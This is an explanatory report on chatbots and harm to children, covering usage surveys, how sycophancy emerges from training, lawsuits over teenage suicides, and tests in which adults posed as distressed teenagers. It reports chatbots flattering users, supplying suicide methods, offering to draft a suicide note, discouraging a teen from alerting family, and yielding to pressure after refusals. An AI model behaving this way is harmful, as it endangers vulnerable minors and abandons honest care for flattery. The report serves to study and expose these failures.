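# AI and harm to children: the evidence, the proposed protections and the problem of proving cause

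## What are people worried about, and how do children use AI?

Most teenagers in the United States now use chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer in ordinary language. Younger children use them too, often below the age that the companies allow. Over the past few years, parents, doctors and legislators have come to blame chatbots for harms to minors (people under 18) that range from lost learning to suicide, and some families have sued over a child's death. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures that year and 16 states with new laws by the end of July.

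Researchers have fairly good figures on how many children use chatbots, but much weaker ones on how chatbots affect them. This is because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022, companies keep changing their products, and most studies have covered short periods.

### How chatbots work

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical program that developers fit to vast quantities of text from books and websites. The model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next in a text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Nobody writes the replies in advance, and because the picks usually involve chance, the same question can produce different answers. A company can therefore test a chatbot on thousands of questions and still not know what it will produce for the next one.

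A model that can only continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. This makes the chatbot more polite and useful. But people like agreement, and where raters prefer an answer that confirms their opinion to one that corrects it, the training makes the chatbot agree more. The result, even if no one intends it, is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. JCOTS describes the method as optimising for engagement, which is slightly imprecise. The method optimises for the raters' approval, and time spent in the app matters only if a company also uses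 that in training.

People worry that a chatbot will agree with a user who describes a hopeless view of life or a false belief that strangers are following them, which could do more damage than praising a weak essay. Uncritical agreement may also do subtler harm. In an experiment that JCOTS summarises, researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. Uncritical affirmation made later dealings with other people feel more effortful, and the people who received it were less satisfied with their social lives offline. However, a warm and uncritical manner may help some users think aloud without fear of judgement.

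### Companions and everything else

Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are chatbots that companies market for friendship, romance or emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, distinguishes them from "task-oriented" systems such as ChatGPT by their enhanced memory, emotional affirmation and conversational intimacy, which developers design to encourage users to return and confide.

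Teenagers pay little attention to the distinction between companion products and general chatbots. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which ChatGPT was the favourite "companion", at 78%. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. General chatbots have also become more like companions, since their developers now train them to have an appealing personality. JCOTS concluded that the distinction has little meaning for policy. That may go slightly too far, because testers have found companion products markedly worse than general ones in simulated emergencies. But a law or survey that covers only companion products will miss most of the emotional use.

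### The alleged harms

The accusations against AI products fall into roughly these groups:

- Chatbots have validated or encouraged thoughts of self-harm and suicide, or failed to direct a child in danger to help.
- Children become dependent on a chatbot, withdraw from family and friends, and lose practice at the harder business of dealing with people.
- Users slide into delusions, which newspapers have named "AI psychosis": they take a chatbot's inventions for truth and drift away from anyone who might correct them.
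- Chatbots engage minors in sexual role-play, and people use image generators to make sexual pictures of real children.
- Pupils hand over the work by which they would have learned.
- Children confide private matters to companies whose data practices they cannot be expected to understand.

*Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, which Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in May 2026, sorts these risks under five headings, abbreviated as DOSAD: data collection and the loss of privacy, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment that a product can exploit, and dependence, which shows up as compulsive use. They use "social AI" to mean any chatbot with human-like features, even ones as small as the three dots that make it look as if someone is typing, so the term covers ordinary assistants as well as companions.

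Each heading is supported by an argument from child development. Teenagers tell a chatbot things they would be ashamed to tell a person, and a company could use what they say to target advertising at them. Young children attribute minds to objects, and a child who trusts a chatbot is more likely to follow its advice. Adolescents learn how romance works from experience and feedback, which is the reason given for excluding all sexual content from products that minors use. Adolescents also look for belonging, and a chatbot that says "I understand you" exploits that. They have weaker impulse control than adults, which matters with a product that is available at every hour and keeps responding for as long as they use it.

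This opinion article describes the framework as preliminary. All three authors have worked as experts for the US Federal Trade Commission on related questions. DOSAD classifies the ways harm might happen more than the injuries themselves. It places both suicide and schoolwork under overtrust, suicide because a child might follow advice that leads to it. It does not include delusions.

### Are adolescents more vulnerable?

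Much of what these arguments assume about adolescence is well established from decades of psychological research, most of which wasn't about chatbots. The prefrontal cortex, which helps with emotional regulation, impulse control and critical thinking, is still developing during adolescence. Adolescents are also more sensitive than adults to social feedback and reward.

Applying this to AI is an inference. A product that offers constant approval ought to have a stronger hold on someone who craves approval and finds it harder to stop. That is plausible, but few researchers have tested it directly, and some of the evidence cited is less relevant than it looks. Radesky and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 65% of 6- to 10-year-olds believed that an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% that they could trust it with a secret, but that study concerned a voice assistant and predates ChatGPT.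 Their evidence that loneliness is linked to emotional dependence on ChatGPT comes from adults.

SickKids reports research in which children were less active in conversation with AI systems than with people, and less likely to challenge a response or notice an error. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for children's safety online, 13- and 14-year-olds trusted chatbots' advice more than older teenagers did. However, JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors. It also quotes a warning from the American Psychological Association that age is "not a foolproof marker" of maturity. Temperament, isolation and earlier trauma may matter as much as age. Nobody has yet shown that the same chatbot does more harm to a typical 15-year-old than to a typical 30-year-old. The case for treating minors differently rests on general knowledge of child development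 and on the law's usual caution about children.

### How many children use AI, and for what

For *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), Pew Research Center asked US teenagers whether they ever use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Of those surveyed, 64% said yes, and 28% used one daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used by a wide margin, at 59%, while 9% used Character.AI, the best-known companion chatbot.

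A few months earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had published a seemingly contradictory figure: 72% of teenagers had used an AI "companion", more than half of them regularly. Much of the gap comes from the definition of a companion, which could include ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them for personal conversation, according to *Hopefully not Grok's companions*, a BusinessGhana news report on the survey. The 72% should therefore not be read as the share who have an artificial friend. Common Sense also has a position in the debate, since it recommends that nobody under 18 use companions, but its results include benefits as well as problems. About a third of the companion users had felt uncomfortable with something the product said or did, and nearly 40% said they had applied social skills from the chatbot in real life.

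Newer surveys include younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used chatbots, and that 24% used some kind of AI every day. A separate survey by the same organisation, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), put use at 77% among teenagers and 36% among 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots require users to be 13. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot". NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported the highest figure, 90%, among students surveyed by the Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent suicide among the young. But *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these students came from schools already enrolled in one of the foundation's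 programmes, so they may not be representative of US students.

Teenagers mostly use chatbots for everyday purposes. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same Pew survey, found that 57% of teenagers had used them to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Use for emotional support or advice was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers.

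Mental health advice seems to be the fastest-growing use. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% of respondents aged 12 to 21 had turned to generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The research institute RAND led that survey in February and March 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 19.2% for a similar question put to the same age group in November 2025.

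Both totals include 18- to 21-year-olds, who seek such advice more often (22.2% in the earlier survey and 24.1% in the later one). Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the published percentages and weights imply that the share who had asked for this kind of advice rose from about 8% in early 2025 to about 16% by November. Part of that rise could come from changes in method, since the team altered the wording slightly and drew its second sample from one survey panel instead of two. Of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice by November, 63.3% had told no one and 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though McBain and colleagues caution that people may be responding to flattery rather than quality.

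*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reported that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support, with much higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Differences in wording and sampling, rather than in actual use, probably explain some of the gap between this figure and the American ones.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Main figure |
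|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Feb–March 2025 | 1,058 in the US, aged 12–21 | 13.1% had sought mental health advice from AI |
| Common Sense Media | April–May 2025 | 1,060 in the US, aged 13–17 | 72% had used a "companion" |
| Pew Research Center | Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 in the US, aged 13–17 | 64% use chatbots |
| McBain and colleagues | Nov 2025 | 1,009 in the US, aged 12–21 | 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot |
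| The Jed Foundation | Oct 2025–April 2026 | Over 5,500 students in 21 US schools and districts | 90% had used a chatbot |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 in the US, aged 9–17 | 67% had used chatbots |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published Oct 2026 | 1,211 in the US, aged 9–17 | 65% had used a chatbot or companion in their free time |

### What parents and children think

Parents underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots. McClain and colleagues surveyed one parent of each teenager, and 51% of the parents said that their child used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. Another 28% of parents did not know, and 42% had never talked with their child about the subject. Most parents accept chatbots for finding information (79%) and for schoolwork (58%). Emotional support was the only use on Pew's list that a majority opposed (58%), while 18% accepted it. Acceptance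 was higher, at 30%, among parents in households with incomes under $30,000, perhaps partly because of the price of the alternatives.

More teenagers expect AI to affect their own lives for the better over the next 20 years (36%) than for the worse (15%). For society, 31% expect a positive effect and 26% a negative one. When McClain and colleagues asked the pessimists to explain in their own words, about a third mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, more than mentioned jobs. The injuries that dominate the lawsuits did not stand out in their answers, although Pew's question was about society at large, not children. In a poll that Common Sense Media (2026) released with two polling firms in March, children were generally more optimistic than parents about AI in the near term, but both groups agreed that safeguards are needed.

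Children also report problems. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 42% of daily users said a month without AI would be very or somewhat hard, compared with 20% of all users. Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% had seen something they felt "wasn't OK" or was not meant for their age. Only a third of those children told an adult they trusted.

### Five things that "AI harms children" can mean

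People who disagree about whether AI harms children often have different claims in mind, and evidence for one claim may give little support to the others.

1. A product behaves dangerously. A tester who poses as a 13-year-old and receives output that could hurt a child has found a hazard, whether or not any child was ever hurt.
2. Young people who use the product fare worse than those who do not. This is a statement about two groups, and a survey can establish it.
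3. Using the product makes outcomes worse on average. This is a claim about cause, and it requires a comparison between users and otherwise similar non-users, ideally in an experiment that assigns the use by lot.
4. The product caused one particular child's injury. Lawyers call this specific causation. They distinguish it from general causation, the question whether a product can cause that kind of harm at all.
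5. The company is legally responsible. That depends on what the law requires of the company as well as on what happened to the child.

Much of the public argument infers cause from differences between groups. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it measured AI use and loneliness at a single point in time, so it cannot show which came first. AI use may make children lonely, or lonely children may turn to chatbots, which would be reverse causation. Common Sense Media offers both explanations, and both could be true, with unhappy children seeking out a chatbot that then makes them unhappier.

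Confounding is a different problem, in which a third factor influences both AI use and the outcome, creating or distorting a link between them. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* gives a likely example from a survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used generative AI for their mental health. A lack of support at home could make a teenager miserable even if they never used a chatbot. A researcher who compared users with non-users without knowing about their families might attribute the misery to AI.

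A chatbot's average effect on children can also differ from its effect on a particular child. Suppose a chatbot slightly cheers up 999 teenagers out of 1,000 and pushes the last one into a crisis. A study of the average might well find a benefit, but that wouldn't rule out the harm to that one teenager. Equally, proof that a chatbot harmed one child would not show that children in general are worse off for using chatbots.

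A company can be held legally responsible even when the science on harm is unsettled. JCOTS points to the $375 million verdict that New Mexico's attorney general won against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. At the time, scientists were still debating whether social media harms young people's mental health on average.

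## What is known about the deaths blamed on chatbots?

Much of the alarm about chatbots and children goes back to the suicides of a few teenagers whose parents afterwards found their long conversations with a chatbot. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits. The complaint that opens a lawsuit gives one side's account, and the family's lawyers choose which messages to quote. The companies' replies are selective too. It therefore matters whether a claim comes from the chat logs themselves, the family's reading of them, or what people know about the rest of the child's life.

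### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14, and died in February 2024. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys, or "Dany". The conversations that his mother, Megan Garcia, has made public include declarations of love, sexual role-play and discussion of suicide, which he brought up. At one point the chatbot asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed doubts, it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it.

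His last exchange is harder to interpret. According to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, he promised to come home to Dany, the chatbot, which asked him to do so as soon as possible, and when he asked what would happen if he came home right now, it answered "Please do, my sweet king". He died moments later. In light of his death, the reply looks like encouragement, but it doesn't mention death, and a program continuing a love story could easily have produced it for a user who didn't mean suicide by "come home". The earlier exchange is much stronger evidence of dangerous output.

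Garcia blames the chatbot for her son's whole decline. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that she described a sociable, athletic boy who in 2023 left the basketball team, fell behind at school and shut himself in his room. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist. The therapist, who did not know that he used Character.AI, saw him five times, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. The order of events fits Garcia's account, but it would also fit a depression that began for other reasons and made the app more attractive to him.

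Five days before he died, his parents took away his phone after trouble at school. That same day he wrote in his journal that Dany was constantly on his mind and that it hurt. The entry is good evidence of a strong attachment, but in his last week he had also been punished and separated from the chatbot. In written testimony for a US Senate hearing, Garcia (2025) said the companies had "designed their chatbot products to hook our children". The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that Character.AI's developer denied her allegations in court (Tuquero, 2025).

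### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old honour student in Colorado, died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents learned only in 2025 that she had discussed suicide with Hero, a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a video game character. Washington Post reporters read 300 pages of her conversations for *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), the fullest account of her case.

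Hero gave her some sensible advice, suggesting that she tell people in her life how she felt and encouraging her to see the therapist her mother had made an appointment with. When she wrote that there was no hope and she was going to write a suicide letter, it told her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." But its tone stayed optimistic as her messages grew darker, and Character.AI had no pop-up directing users in crisis to a helpline. The company confirmed to The Washington Post that it introduced one only around October 2024, roughly two years after launch.

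Her parents allege that the app cut her off from her family and friends, and that she told it almost daily that she was contemplating self-harm. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told CBS News that chatbots had sent Juliana sexually explicit content. Of Hero's replies, Montoya said, "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization." Character.AI declined to comment on the litigation and said it takes users' safety very seriously. Google, which the family also sued, said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

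Juliana had felt left out by her friends, and Montoya had noticed that she was struggling, so she had booked the therapist. Juliana died about a week before the appointment. Montoya believes that her daughter expressed a wish to die only on the app, but Juliana had also posted about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, and one post seemed to refer to suicide. Nobody in the family saw those posts in time either. The published conversations give stronger support to the claim that the product missed a chance to get her urgent help than to the claim that Hero talked her into suicide.

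The phrase "I will shift", which both Juliana and Setzer wrote repeatedly in their journals, has attracted a lot of attention. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) connects it with a belief that Juliana could join the character in its reality. But police took it to mean moving one's consciousness to another reality, an idea discussed in online forums. The two teenagers may have picked it up there, although Juliana's parents say she also discussed it with Hero.

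### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, used ChatGPT for schoolwork from September 2024. By late November he was writing to it about feeling numb and seeing no meaning in life. He died on 11 April 2025. His family's lawyers and OpenAI have both had access to the chat history and have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

*A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), a New York Times article, reports that ChatGPT at first answered the teenager with empathy and hope. It repeatedly recommended that he tell someone how he felt, and his father found helpline messages "again and again" in the log. From January onwards, it also gave him information about suicide methods when he asked. After an attempt in March, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room for his family to find, so that someone would try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not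 to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." In his last week, according to Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), it told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to draft a suicide note.

The two sides also cite different counts. Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the Senate that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's lawyers replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports 74 warnings against suicide, based on The Washington Post's analysis of data from the family's lawyers. The last two figures may differ because OpenAI counted advice to talk to trusted people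 as well as referrals to crisis services. The 1,275 mentions are hard to interpret because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. All of these totals matter less than what ChatGPT wrote at the worst moments.

His parents believe that he would be alive without ChatGPT, and they blame decisions at OpenAI. When first released, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. They allege that, to keep people engaged, OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the company made the change because experts had advised that continued dialogue might support people better, and because users found it jarring when the chatbot cut them off.

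The Raines also point to a further loosening of the rules in February 2025 and to the rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing is weak evidence, because Adam might also have written more if his crisis was deepening for another reason.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It mainly argues that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from several years before he first used it. He had also written that he repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted, in the weeks before he died, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted "selective portions" of the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI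 later added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

OpenAI has also conceded publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A senior executive, Fidji Simo, told employees that some replies in Adam's last days showed areas where the safeguards "did not work as intended".

Adam had other difficulties. His basketball team had dropped him in his first year of high school. He had switched to online schooling at home because of a bowel illness, and he became more isolated and slept late into the day. He was taking medication, and he had told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. But his grades had improved, he went to the gym with his brother almost every night, and he was looking forward to going back to school. Neither his mother, who is a therapist, nor her husband had realised how much he was suffering. The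 New York Times concluded that the reason for his death is "impossible to know with certainty".

If Adam's account of his own past was accurate, ChatGPT did not start his suicidal thoughts. There is still reason to think it made his death in April 2025 more likely, because some of its replies in the log helped him plan and one discouraged him from letting his family find out.

### The Habib complaint

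The most recent of the four cases has the least public information. In October 2026 the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his son's suicide. The suit is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the family, says Mathias was healthy, at the top of his class and had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

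If this account is right, the case is important because OpenAI could not point to earlier illness, as it does with Adam Raine. But the whole account, including what the police found, comes from the family's lawyers. An absence of known problems is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the parents of the other three teenagers did not know what their children were telling a chatbot, and Adam's parents did not know how bad things were. OpenAI has said of the coordinated cases as a group that it will start with the facts and handle them with care and respect. The full log should at least show whether ChatGPT or Mathias first brought up death.

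### What a transcript can show

A complete transcript is unusually good evidence of a conversation. It gives the exact words and time of each message, so a reader can check who first mentioned suicide, whether the chatbot offered help, and what happened next. Readers can also use it to test both sides' accounts. Juliana's parents accuse Character.AI of not pointing her to resources. The log shows that the chatbot, Hero, encouraged her to attend therapy but did not respond adequately to an emergency, which it treated as a low mood.

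The published transcripts are rarely complete. The Raines declined to give The New York Times the full record, and the newspaper quoted examples that were already in their complaint. Character.AI transcripts are also harder to interpret because users can edit the chatbot's replies. The word "edited" appears beneath some of the messages in Setzer's account, and his mother could not tell from her copies whether the original replies were better or worse. A log also cannot verify what a teenager wrote about his own life. OpenAI's evidence that Adam had been suicidal for years is what he typed into ChatGPT, which may well be true but is not a medical record.

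No transcript shows what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager who had no chatbot might have told a friend or a parent, or might have told nobody. Reiley, whose adult daughter Sophie died after confiding in ChatGPT, told the television station WKBW that this is what she "won't and can't know". The same uncertainty applies when parents intervene. In one of the lawsuits against Character.AI, a New York family says that their 14-year-old daughter attempted suicide, and survived, after her mother cut off her access to the app. The family sees the attempt as the result of a dependence that the company created. That could be true, and so could the daughter's own account, in a letter, that the chatbots were an escape and made her feel loved.

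Transcripts may also make the chatbot look more important than it was, because a child's chats with it leave a full written record, while most conversations at school or at home leave none. Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert, told The New York Times that people have many reasons for thinking about ending their lives and that "it's rarely one thing".

Despite these limits, some inferences are stronger than others. When a chatbot discourages a boy from letting his family find out, it takes few assumptions to conclude that the reply lost him a chance of rescue. It takes many more to conclude that months of flattering conversation changed someone's whole view of life, which is roughly what the Habib family will have to show.

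### What the news coverage adds up to

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) is a systematic study of news coverage. The team searched, mainly on Google News, for reports of a specific person whose mental health had deteriorated or reached a crisis around the time of chatbot use, and found 71 articles on 36 cases. Two people coded each article for the outcome, the evidence and the wording about cause.

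Some figures in the review's abstract are labelled as shares of "cases", which cannot be right, because several of the denominators are larger than 36. According to the methods section, the unit is the media report, so a death that five newspapers covered could count five times.

| What the articles contained | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Suicide death as the outcome | 35 of 61 |
| A fatal outcome, in reports on minors | 19 of 21 |
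| A fatal outcome, in reports on adults aged 18–64 | 17 of 35 |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the evidence | 34 of 61 |
| Police or medical documents as the evidence | 1 of 61 |
| "Alleged" as the main causal wording | 33 of 61 |
| "Caused" as the main causal wording | 5 of 61 |
| An explicit mention of alternative explanations | 4 of 71 |

Most journalists wrote "alleged", the appropriate word for an untested complaint, although Chung and colleagues had expected many articles to use causal language stronger than their evidence. The journalists were much worse at telling readers what else might explain the event. In 38 of the 71 articles, the person's mental health history was unknown or went unmentioned. Readers of these articles learn what the chatbot wrote but have little basis for judging how much it mattered.

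The gap between minors and adults does not mean that chatbots are deadlier for children, or that 90% of children who get into difficulty with one will die. The 19 fatal reports on minors may concern far fewer than 19 children, because several reports can cover the same death. All ten articles about Character.AI, for example, involved minors, and the app's best-known cases are the ones described above. The adult reports included more people who went to hospital and survived. Families of a living child probably have more reason to keep the story private, while an adult who recovers can choose to tell it.

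A death is more newsworthy than less serious harm and more likely to lead to a lawsuit, which gives journalists named parties and documents to quote. Of the 45 articles that Chung and colleagues could code for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The articles all date from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022. On the first day of that period, Juliana's parents sued and the Senate heard from Garcia and Raine.

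One case can also lead to the discovery of another. Montoya went to the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, after finding her daughter's posts. The family recovered the chats only after a lawyer there noticed similarities between Juliana's notebooks and Setzer's. Other cases may have gone unnoticed because nobody thought to look, so the true number could be higher than the news suggests. However, some of the reported deaths may have had little to do with the chatbot.

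Researchers cannot calculate a rate of such deaths from a news search, because it does not provide the total number of relevant deaths among a defined group of users or the size of that group. It also leaves out nearly everyone who talked to a chatbot about suicide and lived. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Tuquero calculates to be about 1.2 million people of all ages. The conversations may have helped some of them and harmed others, but news coverage does not show the proportions.

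### Clinical and official records

Doctors' reports should be better evidence, since clinicians can examine a patient and take a history, but few of them concern minors. The 35 "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) are publications, including opinion articles and the news review by Chung and colleagues. The largest clinical series it summarizes, by Olsen and colleagues, covers 38 patients of a psychiatric service whose records linked chatbot use to worse symptoms, mostly delusions, suicidality and eating disorders. The patients' median age was 28, and the study could not establish cause.

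A smaller case series by Altinisik and colleagues describes three autistic people, including two boys aged 14 and 17. The 14-year-old died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. His case closely resembles Setzer's, so it should not be counted as a separate death.

Official findings are scarcer still. In these four cases the public knows mainly what the police recorded, such as that Character.AI was open on Juliana's phone when officers arrived. This confirms that she was using the app around the time of her death, but such a report does not assess how much the app contributed. The Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation into AI companions and child safety in September 2025, but it concerns the companies' products and practices in general. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots have no adequate system for reporting incidents. A death tends to become known as a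 possible chatbot case only if the family gets into the child's account and takes what they find to a lawyer or a journalist.

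## How do chatbots respond to young people in danger?

Researchers can test how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager by posing as one, without waiting for a family to release a transcript. Typically, an adult sends the chatbot scripted messages, and clinicians or other trained raters grade the replies. Unlike the lawsuits, these tests can show how many different chatbots respond to the same crisis described in the same words.

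Most of the tests are much simpler than a real conversation. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed them and found that most consist of a single message and a single reply. Fewer follow a script over several turns, and others try to get past the safeguards. Raters usually look for empathy and for a referral to a crisis line or another source of help. Clinicians recommend much the same for a suicidal young person, but the adults who set these criteria have seldom asked young people which replies they find helpful.

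### General chatbots and companions

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between companion chatbots and general assistants. The study covered 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. One investigator played an adolescent in three scenarios adapted from medical teaching cases: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced which reply.

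| Share of conversations in which the chatbot's replies | General assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Were fully appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Were fully empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised that the adolescent needed further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Gave a referral to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The companions did worse even on empathy, which is much of what their makers advertise. Zuromski and colleagues suggest that the cause is design, since a product built to keep a user emotionally engaged will be bad at setting limits. That may be right, but the general assistants also came from much larger companies, which can afford more safety staff. The general assistants had a median of about 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the companions. All ten general assistants had a written policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions.

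Nine of the 15 companions set a minimum age of 18, so the companies could also object that many of these products are not meant for minors. However, only nine of the 25 chatbots checked age in any way, and Brewster and colleagues counted typing in a date of birth as a check. The study held one conversation per chatbot and scenario, so it is weak evidence about any single product, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be explained by a few unlucky replies.

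Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested whether ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship would endorse harmful or unwise plans. Clark played three troubled teenagers, each with two such plans. The paper reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), although its tables add up to 20. The two companion chatbots endorsed 58% and the other eight endorsed 25%.

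Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without speaking to another person, which accounted for nearly half of all the endorsements. Four supported a boy with symptoms of mania who wanted to leave school, three supported a 14-year-old who was considering a date with a 24-year-old teacher, and none supported trying cocaine. Clark had praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a position, which probably raised the number of endorsements. But teenagers also press for approval, and some of the chatbots objected at first and then gave in.

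Three chatbots also encouraged the depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", which Clark intended as a euphemism for suicide. It was not clear that they had detected this meaning. When the teenagers mentioned suicide openly, all ten chatbots responded immediately.

### The test with 13-year-olds' accounts

The most widely quoted test is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The centre, which campaigns for regulation of online platforms, registered three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds: one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. Researchers sent ChatGPT 20 prepared requests from each account. ChatGPT gave the depressed girl's account advice about self-harm within two minutes and a suicide plan after 65 minutes. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports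 that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then the dangerous detail.

The researchers sent each of the 60 requests to OpenAI's model 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful, which gives the centre's headline failure rate of 53%. Zuromski and colleagues give 44%, which is the rate for the requests about suicide and self-harm alone (176 of 400). The rate was 66% for eating disorders and 50% for substance abuse.

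Both percentages come from 1,200 answers that the researchers collected through a programming interface, which sends text straight to the model without a teenager's account. Zuromski and colleagues nevertheless present theirs as describing what ChatGPT told a user registered as 13. On the teenage accounts, 45 of the 60 requests led to a harmful answer, compared with 36 that did so at least once in 20 attempts through the interface. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app may have made the model more compliant. Another likely reason for the difference is that the researchers kept pushing after a refusal when they used the accounts.

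The percentages also depend on the requests, which the centre wrote to probe for dangerous answers, and on its broad definition of "harmful" as anything that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. They therefore do not measure how often teenagers receive such answers. Still, writing a suicide plan for a 13-year-old's account is harmful under any reasonable definition, and even a low failure rate could hurt some teenagers when millions of them use a product.

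Other general chatbots had serious problems that summer. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given to a US Senate hearing, describes Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp. When messages from the teenage test accounts clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five.

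### Plain statements and hints

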